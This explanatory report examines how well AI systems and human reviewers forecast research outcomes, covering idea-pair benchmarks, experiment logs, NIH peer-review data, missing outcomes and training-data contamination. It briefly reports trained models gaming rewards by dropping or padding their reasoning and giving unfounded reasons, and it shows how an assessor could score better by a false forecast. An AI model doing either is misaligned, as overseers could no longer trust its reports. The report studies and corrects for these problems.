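The experts answered each pair once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing. Five researchers voted on each of the 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22, compared with 29 for the system. The system's lead of 15 percentage points therefore amounts to seven pairs. If the system's errors were unrelated to the majority's, the two would disagree on about 23 pairs, and two equally good forecasters would split those 15 to 8 or more unevenly about one time in five. The best expert on each topic scored a combined 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those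 experts using the same 45 answers, which inflates their score.

The experts may have found these pairs very hard. Their individual answers matched the majority vote 75% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. Researchers might do considerably better with more time or ordinary pairs.

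### The advantage of a paper's own method

Researchers seldom publish a method that performs worse than the older ones they compare it with. Since both ideas in a pair come from one paper, many pairs probably compare the paper's own method with a baseline, an older method included for comparison. A forecaster who could tell which was which would score well without judging either idea. If the paper's own method performed better in 75% of the pairs, always choosing it would score 75%, and the system's 77% would show very little skill.

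Wen and colleagues tested for several shortcuts. They divided the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won, the older idea had won, or the two had appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, whereas a system that always picked the newer idea would have got every pair wrong when the older idea had won. When they divided the pairs by length, they found a slight preference for longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect.

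They also had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, and kept 289. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs where the winning idea had more of a given feature and on 69% of the rest. For the 34 features with the weakest results, which included complexity and specialisation, it was still right on 61% of pairs where the winning idea had less of the feature.

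These tests make it unlikely that a single simple rule explains the 77%. They are weaker evidence against a combination of small cues, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on spurious features can't be ruled out. They also argue that an easy shortcut would have helped the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which improved only from 45% to 54% with the same training. But that model's training data end in 2021, so it may be unable to distinguish a 2022 baseline from a 2024 method. Scoring the rule "choose the paper's own method" on the same test pairs would be a more direct check.

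The unpublished projects are a better test in this respect, because nobody had selected them for success. Researchers recruited by Si and colleagues had carried out these ideas regardless of how they turned out, and Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (64%). Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The drop from 77% on the published pairs would be expected if publication had made those pairs easier. It could also be due to chance or to the subject, since all the unpublished projects concerned ways of prompting language models.

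### Pairs from public leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan took their answers from leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. They formed 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, each covering one benchmark. The two ideas in a pair can come from different papers, which weakens the advantage of a paper's own method. But the two papers may have used different data or settings, a problem Wen and colleagues avoided by taking both ideas from the same paper.

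Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two main ways. In the first, it learned only to name the winner. In the second, it was trained on explanations taken from papers, then by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasons and earned rewards for naming the right winner. The table shows two versions of the second method, which use different reinforcement-learning algorithms. All scores follow the both-orders rule, so guessing independently in each order would earn 25%.

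| Model | 869 leaderboard pairs | 705 pairs from other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Trained to name the winner | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Trained with reasons (DAPO) | 71% | 48% | 62% |
| Trained with reasons (Dr. GRPO) | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 61% | 46% | – |

Mule and colleagues divided the data by idea, not by date, so the main test pairs come from the same period as the training pairs, and often from the same leaderboards. These leaderboards all concern language tasks. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the trained models lost nearly all their lead over GPT-5. GPT-5's score also fell, so those pairs were probably harder, but the trained models' scores fell much further. Much of what the trained models had learned therefore seems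 specific to language benchmarks. The results on Wen and colleagues' pairs are more encouraging, because Mule and colleagues tested the models on them without further training and the ideas had not appeared in the training data.

Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest leaderboard pairs, those with the largest gap in scores. Mule and colleagues suggest that this is because newer ideas are often better, which is a reasonable explanation for a leaderboard. But a funder can't use age to choose between two new proposals.

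The models' written reasons did not reliably show how they chose. One model trained by reinforcement learning alone stopped giving reasons while still earning points for the format of its answer. When Mule and colleagues penalised short replies, it repeated three or four sentences before naming the winner. The Dr. GRPO model, which did best on both outside tests, often gave superficial reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. It may have relied on signs of novelty, which would help on pairs drawn from papers that promote a new method, but its stated reasons don't prove this.

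### Later models without special training

The untuned models that Wen and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Several later tests use programs that AI agents wrote and ran while working on machine-learning tasks. These tests can include solutions that would never have appeared in a paper.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formed 18,438 pairs from 895 such programs. Given the code and a report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the more complex program scored 50.8%. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so the test contains far less information than 18,438 independent comparisons would. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much weaker at ranking longer lists, where its order had a correlation of only about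 0.23 with the true one.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of programs from the records of agents that improve their programs step by step. The correct choice in each pair was the program whose later versions reached the higher score. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 64.7% to 67.4% of the pairs. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when an agent could first run small trials for five minutes, a much larger gain than from switching between the three models. The original agents had spent more effort on programs that scored well early, so the correct answers partly reflect where the effort went, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge.

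In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked newer models to predict a score instead of a winner. Three AI models proposed changes to working programs on eight tasks and then carried them out, which gave 269 usable outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm in 82% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on proposals to a funder, which are all intended to improve something. The researchers had requested harmful changes half the time, and a forecaster may recognise an idea written to make things worse.

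The models were less accurate at predicting the size of a change. Even Opus 5.5's predictions explained only about half the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because the best model predicted a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was two. But an unusually large result is partly luck, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate such results on average.

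A funder needs the opposite comparison, which measures the average actual change for a given prediction. The slopes of the best-fitting lines for the two comparisons multiply to R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 and the first slope was 0.61, so the second is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is about 0.7. By this measure the predictions were somewhat too large, and a user should shrink them.

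Knowing the likely size of a change can reverse a choice between two ideas. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) distinguishes a candidate's probability of winning from its expected reward. Suppose one training method has a 60% chance of beating another by one point and a 40% chance of losing by five. A forecaster scored on pairwise accuracy would do best to pick the first method, even though its expected result is 1.4 points worse than the other's (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

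### Forecasting with records of past experiments

The forecasters in most of these tests had to rely largely on general knowledge, whereas a working research team can also consult its earlier results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such results help. A "world model" predicts the consequences of actions, and here each action is an experiment. The researchers collected 2,653 records, which had taken 171,862 hours of computing on H100 chips to produce. The records came from nine research environments, ranging from training small language models from scratch to making a finished model run faster.

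Each environment has a reference system, such as a 100-million-parameter language model with a fixed training recipe. An experiment changes the code or the recipe, and its outcome is the gain over the reference score. Claude Opus 5 read about the environment and the proposed change, then gave its median estimate of the gain, which suits scoring by absolute error. Wang and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual gains put the experiments in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

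| Environment | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Better of two simple methods, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 100-million-parameter model | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Improving a model's mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Improving a model's programming | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Making a model run faster | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
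| Mean | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The records here came from the same environment as the new experiments. One of the simple methods, nearest-neighbour prediction, finds the most similar past experiments and predicts their median gain. The other, ridge regression, fits a weighted sum of each experiment's features. On average, the better of the two with records outperformed Opus 5 without them, so part of the benefit of records doesn't require a language model. But Opus 5 made better use of the records than either method in all five environments.

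Records from other environments helped less. Wang and colleagues tested this on five environments for training small language models. For each one, they gave Opus 5 only the records from the other four. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation rose in all five environments, but in two the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. The average error in the predicted size of the gain fell by only 7%, so the records improved the order of the predictions more than their accuracy.

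Past results can mislead, as they did in an experiment with Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). But the reference system in this environment already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the change would worsen it by 0.035. This is a single case, but the nearest-neighbour method did poorly in that environment overall, with a rank correlation of −0.17.

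Adding records also helped more than using a better model or longer reasoning. On the 100-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, with R² for Opus 5.5 rising from 0.35 to 0.49, so the small effect of reasoning effort may not hold for other tasks.

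To test whether better forecasts lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues had each method choose three experiments from groups of 16. They measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best in the group. For the 100-million-parameter model, the average shortfall was 0.0132 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0028 for Opus 5 without records and 0.0007 for Opus 5 with them. Across the five environments, records from the same environment reduced the shortfall by 58% on average. But repeated runs of the unchanged 100-million-parameter reference system varied with a standard deviation of 0.0054, so in a single round of choices a team would hardly notice the 0.0021 gain from adding records.

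In a longer test, Opus 5 chose three experiments in each of eight rounds and saw the results as it went along. Starting with 244 records from the same environment improved the best gain it found by 16%, and starting with 244 from other environments improved it by 12%. The five repetitions of this test drew on the same 231 experiments, so they are not fully independent. These improvements also don't account for the experiments needed to produce the 244 records, which are about ten times as many as the 24 the model could choose. The method is most attractive to a team that already has the records. For that team, predicting 16 outcomes costs about $6, compared with roughly $127 for running one typical experiment.

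### Why complete logs give better answers than published tables

Suppose a laboratory tries 20 changes to a training method and four of them help. It publishes only those four, each compared with the old method. A tester who works from the papers gets four questions, and can answer all of them correctly by always predicting that the new method wins. If the tester works from the laboratory's log instead, there are 20 questions, and the same prediction is right on only four. The log also gives the tester a base rate, 20%, to compare forecasters with.

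A log can also include outcomes that never reach a results table, such as a run that crashed or produced no valid score. Wang and colleagues recorded the status of such runs and recommend preserving experiments that bring no improvement. Someone assessing a proposal has to allow for these failures too.

Questions drawn from experiment logs are also cleaner than those drawn from papers. A log can record the exact change to the code, whereas a summary drawn from a paper relies on text written by people who already knew the result. All the experiments in one environment share a baseline and a success metric, so the tester can score the predicted size of a change as well as its direction. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, so the tester can set aside differences too small to be meaningful, which is seldom possible with a table that gives one score per method.

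These advantages depend on detailed logs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 training runs and had them predict the rest. Measured against a baseline that repeats the last value, Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.70 on detailed logs of models trained from scratch, but 0.31 on logs that individual users had posted online. The posted logs had about seven measurements, compared with 59 in the detailed ones. When the researchers thinned the detailed logs to match, with similar noise, even a curve fitted with hindsight became less accurate. The drop was almost large enough to account for the whole difference.

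Zhao and colleagues also confirm that past runs help with prediction. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three similar completed runs reduced its error by 39%. A purely numerical method given the same three runs did about equally well, with a skill of 0.82 against the model's 0.80, so in this task the benefit came mainly from the runs themselves.

A large set of logged runs can test only a few distinct predictions. In another of their tests, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, freezing part of the model early in training in half of them. Given a description of this change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change, so a forecaster who knew only that freezing this part does harm would also have got all 36 right. The more informative result is that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a loss of 0.098 from the change, close to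 the measured 0.116.

Complete logs also have a selection problem, because they contain only the experiments that somebody chose to run. An agent that always builds on its best result, like those in Foster and colleagues' data, leaves little evidence about the ideas it abandoned early. Most logged experiments are also narrower than a research proposal. Suppose a team hopes to halve its model's rate of abandoned correct answers. A log of earlier training runs might help predict the effect of a different reward or a new mix of practice conversations. It would be much less useful to a funder comparing the team's method with one that has the model check a reference text, unless the log also contained experiments on such checking.

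## The later fate of research plans

A research plan can take years, and its outcome can be judged by whether the team finished, reached its target or published, and by whether other people cited or used the work. A tester has to choose one of these measures to score the AI's assessment against, and a plan often succeeds by one measure and fails by another.

In the running example, the first team aimed for a failure rate of 20% but got it down only to 24%, and a second team later reached 17%. With a few more invented details, the first team's plan might end like this.

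| Measure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Did the team report its results by the deadline? | Yes |
| Promised result | Was the failure rate 20% or lower? | No |
| Publication | Did a conference accept the team's paper within two years? | Yes |
| Citations | Did the paper get more citations than the conference's median paper? | No, because most authors cite the second team |
| Adoption | Did any developer use the method within four years? | Yes, in the second team's version |

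An assessor who thought the plan would succeed is right by three of these measures and wrong by two. Whether the project produced the promised result is the measure closest to what the proposal set out to do, but somebody has to read each proposal and report to check. Citations are much easier to collect for thousands of projects, so large studies usually rely on them. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that citations are a poor measure of scientific impact. Authors tend to cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite statistically significant results more often than equally relevant null results.

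### How well human reviewers predict

Human reviewers have scored proposals for decades, so AI assessors can be compared with their record. The most data comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. NIH gives each application a percentile score based on its reviewers' ratings. Lower is better, so an application at the 10th percentile is in the best tenth of those its panel reviewed.

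*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of about 130,000 funded NIH grants. Grants that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. This suggests the reviewers could recognise promising work.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. The AUC for identifying grants with above-median citations was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

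The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. But among grants with similar scores, citation counts had a standard deviation of about 600. The scores therefore help predict average results across thousands of grants, but they are little help in predicting which of two good grants will do better.

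Whether this counts against the reviewers depends on range restriction. A score can't explain much of the variation within a group that was selected for having similar scores. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages peer review, illustrate this with a screening test for trainee pilots. Across the full range of applicants, test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, even though the test was very useful for choosing trainees. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Cyril Burt pointed out this fallacy more than half a century ago, but many studies still don't correct for it.

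A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for NIH. The slope that Fang and colleagues report corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between better scores and citations. If citations kept falling at the same rate from the best application to the worst, with the same scatter, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, because at that rate average citations would fall below zero long before the 100th percentile.

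The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fang and colleagues show that scores can barely rank the top 20% of applications, which matters to a funder that can afford only half of its good ones. A funder considering whether to abolish review needs to know whether reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, which can't be determined from data on funded grants. The same distinction applies to AI assessors. An AUC of 0.54 on funded grants is easy to beat, but an assessor that failed to beat it might still be useful for screening out weak applications.

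The funded grants with poor scores are also unusual. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone, because NIH staff saw promise in them. Staff also negotiated changes before making awards, so the plan a team carried out sometimes differed from the one reviewers had scored. Both practices would make poorly scored applications look better than they were and so understate the reviewers' skill. Fang and colleagues note a bias in the other direction, since applications funded despite poor scores often had their budgets cut, which could have reduced their output.

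Review scores were more predictive in another biomedical programme. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between those scores and later citations, even though the programme had funded only 227 of 2,063 applications.

### Forecasting published advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict scientific advances. Its test, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. The events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, prominent AI papers, and records on AI benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on events after its training cutoff, which were close to its results on earlier events.

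| Question type | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Pick the method behind an advance from four options | 79.2% | 25% for guessing |
| Occurrence | Say whether a claimed advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% | 57% for always answering "no" |
| Solution | Propose a method, which another language model grades | 5.0 out of 10 | None |
| Date | Predict the month in which an advance becomes public | 0.27 out of 1 | 0.86 for always giving the average date |

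Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify how an advance might come about but not whether it will happen. The other five models also scored close to 50% on the occurrence questions. That would be a serious weakness in an assessor of proposals, but the result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers built these questions.

All 2,755 occurrence questions with the answer "yes" come from published successes. The 3,656 with the answer "no" are altered versions of such claims, for example with an extra condition. None of them describes a plan that a team tried and failed to carry out, so the test can't measure whether a model would recognise one.

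One of the true claims is that certain drugs would strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. This is usually good reasoning, since most specific predictions about research don't come true. It failed here because the testers had started from a finding they knew had appeared.

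Some of the altered claims may also be true. One paper in the test reports that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the supporting oxide in certain catalysts. The altered version says that a method will show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The testers counted it as false because the paper's abstract doesn't mention that size, but it doesn't rule it out either. GPT-5.4 found the paper through a web search, answered "yes" and was marked wrong.

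Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 unrestricted web search on a sample of 500 events so it could look up what had happened. It chose the right mechanism 96% of the time but answered only 60% of the occurrence questions correctly. Its Brier score was about 0.02 on the true claims and about 0.5 on the altered ones, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Because the papers were available to it, these errors mostly reflect a failure to notice or accept that an altered claim counts as false. Its score of 49.1% without search is therefore weak evidence about its ability to forecast.

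The questions aren't impossible, however. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 AI-related events. People answered 73% of the occurrence questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. The researchers asked participants to skip any event they recognised, but some may still have partly remembered the work. GPT-4o is also much older than GPT-5.4, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

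The 57% baseline may also be slightly too high for a fair comparison with the models. It weights every question equally, whereas Wu and colleagues describe the models' score as an average over the original and altered versions. If that average weights the two versions equally, always answering "no" would score 50%, about the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 showed no skill on these questions by either standard.

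The date questions also have a selection problem. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 to 26 months, but an advance could enter the test only if it had appeared by March 2026. Suppose ten projects finish one per year from 2025 to 2034, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart predicts 2029 for each. That is a reasonable forecast for the ten as a group, but a tester in early 2026 sees only the project that finished in 2025 and concludes that the forecaster was four years too late. The simple comparison, which predicted the average date for every event, also had an advantage because that average was calculated from the answers. GPT-5.4's test events all fell within about seven months, so the average was close to every correct date.

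### Why vague forecasts match more papers

In other tests, the model writes its own forecast and the tester checks it against later papers. *PreScience* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, uses about 100,000 AI papers to test how well models predict which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how many citations the result will get. To predict a contribution, the model writes the title and abstract of a new paper, and another model rates their similarity to the real ones from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged about 5.6. Citation counts were hardest to predict for highly cited papers, which a funder would most like to identify in advance.

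A similarity score of 5.6 is hard to translate into a decision about a proposal. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler outcome in its test, IdeaForecastBench. A model reads the earlier papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and predicts five ideas that researchers will pursue. A second model then checks whether any paper from roughly the next three months matches one of the ideas. The test repeats this for each topic at 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 rounds.

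Scoring forecasts by the number of later papers that match them rewards vagueness. Suppose one system predicts that researchers will find new ways to make language models more reliable. Another predicts that a team will train a model on conversations in which a mistaken user objects, and reward the model only for ending on the correct answer. Dozens of papers will match the first forecast in any month, but perhaps none will match the second. The first system gets the better score, even though its forecast would be useless to a funder.

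Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They had a model rate 832 forecasts for breadth without seeing any later papers. In the broadest group, 41% of forecasts had a match, compared with 21% in the narrowest. When the models worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of Qwen2.5-14B's five ideas had a match in 95% of rounds, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-14B's ideas were also much broader, averaging 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues can't tell how much of this lead comes from breadth, but most of it remained when they required a closer match. It is also unclear what should count as a match. In an earlier version of the study, human judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

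Forecasters who write their own ideas could give 99% to something vague and be right, so asking for a probability with each idea wouldn't solve the problem. It would help if someone else wrote the ideas and every forecaster gave probabilities for the same list. A vague idea would then make the test easier for all of them equally. Assessments of proposals already have this advantage, because the applicants write the plans.

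### Proposals with no outcome

If no paper matches an idea, researchers may have tried it and failed, or they may never have tried it. The same uncertainty affects almost every proposal that a funder rejects. The funder learns what happened to the projects it paid for, but these come from a small and unusual share of the proposals its assessors read.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals. Its expert panel is good at spotting unsound methods, and the funder supports the 20 proposals whose methods look sound. An AI assessor reviews all 100 but can judge only whether each team has enough staff and computing power. It gives well-resourced proposals an 80% chance of success and the others 20%. The last column below shows how many would succeed if the funder supported every proposal.

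| Panel's decision | Assessor's forecast | Proposals | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 80% | 15 | 12 |
| Funded | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected | 80% | 60 | 6 |
| Rejected | 20% | 20 | 2 |

Scoring the assessor only on funded proposals makes it look better than it is. On those proposals it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.23 for always forecasting the base rate of 65%. On all 100 proposals its Brier score is 0.40, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting 21%.

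The assessor does well on the funded proposals because the panel has already removed the ones with unsound methods, and success among the rest depends largely on resources. If the funder replaced the panel with the assessor because of this good score, it would choose from the 75 proposals rated 80%, of which only 18 would succeed. Funding 20 of these at random would produce about five successes, compared with the panel's 13.

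Missing outcomes can therefore distort a score in either direction. Range restriction probably makes NIH's reviewers look worse than they are, because the test excludes the weak applications they screened out. This AI assessor looks better than it is, because someone else screened the proposals.

Publication also filters which projects a tester sees. Suppose that all 13 successful teams publish, but only two of the seven unsuccessful ones do, one from each of the assessor's two groups. A tester who works from published papers sees 13 successes in 15 projects, with 12 of 13 in the 80% group and one of two in the 20% group. The tester would conclude that the assessor was too pessimistic and might raise its forecasts, which would make them less accurate.

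The tester can avoid this by starting from the funder's list of grants instead of from papers, and counting a project with no report as a failure. Fang and colleagues could count the top-scoring NIH grants that earned no citations because the NIH data start from grants. But a list of grants doesn't include outcomes for rejected proposals. Some rejected teams get money from another funder, but that funder selected them, so they don't represent the rest.

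### Running a random share of proposals

The most reliable way to learn how rejected proposals would have turned out is to run a random sample of them. Lindner and Nakamura argue that a valid test of peer review would require funding projects chosen at random from the full range of applications. Researchers who study decision markets, in which forecasts determine which option is carried out, use randomisation to keep forecasters honest.

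Suppose an assessor believes that proposal X has a 50% chance of success and proposal Y a 10% chance. The funder will run whichever gets the higher forecast and score only that forecast. If the assessor is honest, the funder runs X, and the assessor expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it gives X a 0% chance instead, the funder runs Y, and the assessor expects a much better score of 0.09. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that only the chosen action produces an outcome, so nobody will find out that the forecast for X was false.

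*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the remedy, which is to choose at random, with probabilities that can depend on the forecasts. Every proposal must have some chance of being run. *Securities Based Decision Markets* sets out the matching "decision scoring rule", which divides the score for the chosen proposal by its chance of being run. If proposal k has a chance φₖ of being run and its forecast has an expected score of Sₖ, the assessor's expected total is

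φ₁ × (S₁/φ₁) + φ₂ × (S₂/φ₂) + … = S₁ + S₂ + …

The chances cancel, so the assessor expects the same total as if the funder ran and scored every proposal. Suppose the funder runs the higher-rated proposal with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance. An honest assessor now expects a total of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. An assessor that lies by giving X a 0% chance expects 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59, so lying now makes its expected total worse.

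The same weights correct for missing outcomes. In the example with 100 proposals, suppose the funder runs the panel's 20 choices and also picks eight of the 80 rejected proposals at random. Each of the eight had a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so its score counts ten times. The assessor's average score on rejected proposals is 0.46, so the expected estimate is (20 × 0.16 + 10 × 8 × 0.46)/100 = 0.40, which is the true average for all 100. Without the weights, the expected average for the 28 projects would be about 0.25.

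The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off in any one round because a few projects represent many. The table shows how the estimate's standard error depends on how many rejected proposals the funder runs.

| Rejected proposals run | Weight of each | Standard error of the assessor's score | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
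| 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.4 |

Eight extra projects are enough to show that this assessor does worse than a constant forecast, because its true score of 0.40 is about three standard errors worse than the constant forecast's 0.17. They would rarely be enough to separate two assessors whose scores differ by 0.05. Funding them also means giving up several successes, since they produce less than one on average, whereas eight more proposals as good as the panel's choices would produce about five.

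Making the random share very small saves money but makes the scores erratic. If an assessor gives a proposal an 80% chance of success, and the proposal is run and fails after having only a 1% chance of being run, the weighted penalty is 0.64/0.01 = 64. That result would outweigh everything else in the test. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* lists this high variance and large worst-case losses among the method's main drawbacks.

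A funder can't avoid the expense by weighting the proposals it funded, because weighting works only if the funder chose them at random and knows the chance each had of being chosen. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, NIH funded about 3% of applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles. Counting each of these about 30 times would be a mistake, because staff had picked them for their promise and they don't represent the applications that NIH turned down.

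Some funders already select partly by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and funders could then choose among those at random, and note that New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. If reviewers can barely rank the top 20%, such a lottery sacrifices little quality. It also allows a fair test of how well an AI assessor ranks good applications. But it provides no outcomes for the other 80%, so it wouldn't have exposed the assessor that could judge only resources.

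*Proxy Forecasting* proposes a way to avoid randomisation. The funder withholds some information about a proposal, such as the result of a private evaluation, and scores the assessors on how well they predict it. Since the score no longer depends on which proposal the funder runs, the funder can always run the best one. But the private information must be a good guide to the outcome. If it is only another expert's opinion, the assessors earn points for predicting that expert's views, including the mistaken ones.

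## Contamination: when the model already has the answer

A retrospective test uses research that has finished. Its main risk is contamination, which happens when the answer reaches a model in any way before the model makes its forecast.

In the running example, the first team reduced the failure rate to 24% in 2027, and a second team reached 17% a year later. Suppose that in 2029 a tester gives the original proposal to a model whose training data run to the end of 2028, and asks for the probability that the first team will reach 20% or lower. The model outputs 5%. This forecast scores almost perfectly, but a model trained on the first team's paper would probably give the same answer.

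### How the answer reaches the model

Contamination is most direct when the model's training data include the team's paper. Even a faint memory of the paper can greatly improve the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w, so the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of its value without the leak. For example, if the forecast would have been 60% without the leak and the event did not happen, a vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to zero makes it 30%. The Brier score then improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the gain from knowing the answer.

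To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. The Claude models in the earlier Polymarket test beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033, so a few documents per question could account for a lead of that size.

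A result may also become public before its official publication date. If a team gives a talk in March, posts a preprint in May and publishes in a journal in November, a model with an August cutoff may have been trained on the result. For CUSP, their test of scientific forecasting, Wu and colleagues searched several publication and preprint databases and used the earliest date they found. This catches most preprints, but not talks or social media posts.

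A model's stated cutoff date may also be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year. It said there was no record of a meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model had later information, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and some cutoffs cover only the main phase of training, after which training on users' preferences can add newer information.

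A model can also learn the result from later papers without seeing the original. After the second team's success, papers from 2028 might describe training on user objections as standard practice or use it as a baseline. Removing the first team's paper from the training data would not remove this information, and searching the data for the question's wording would not find it.

Web search gives the model another way to find the answer. Testers usually limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using about 100 retrieved pages for each.

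| Share of questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the forecast date | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

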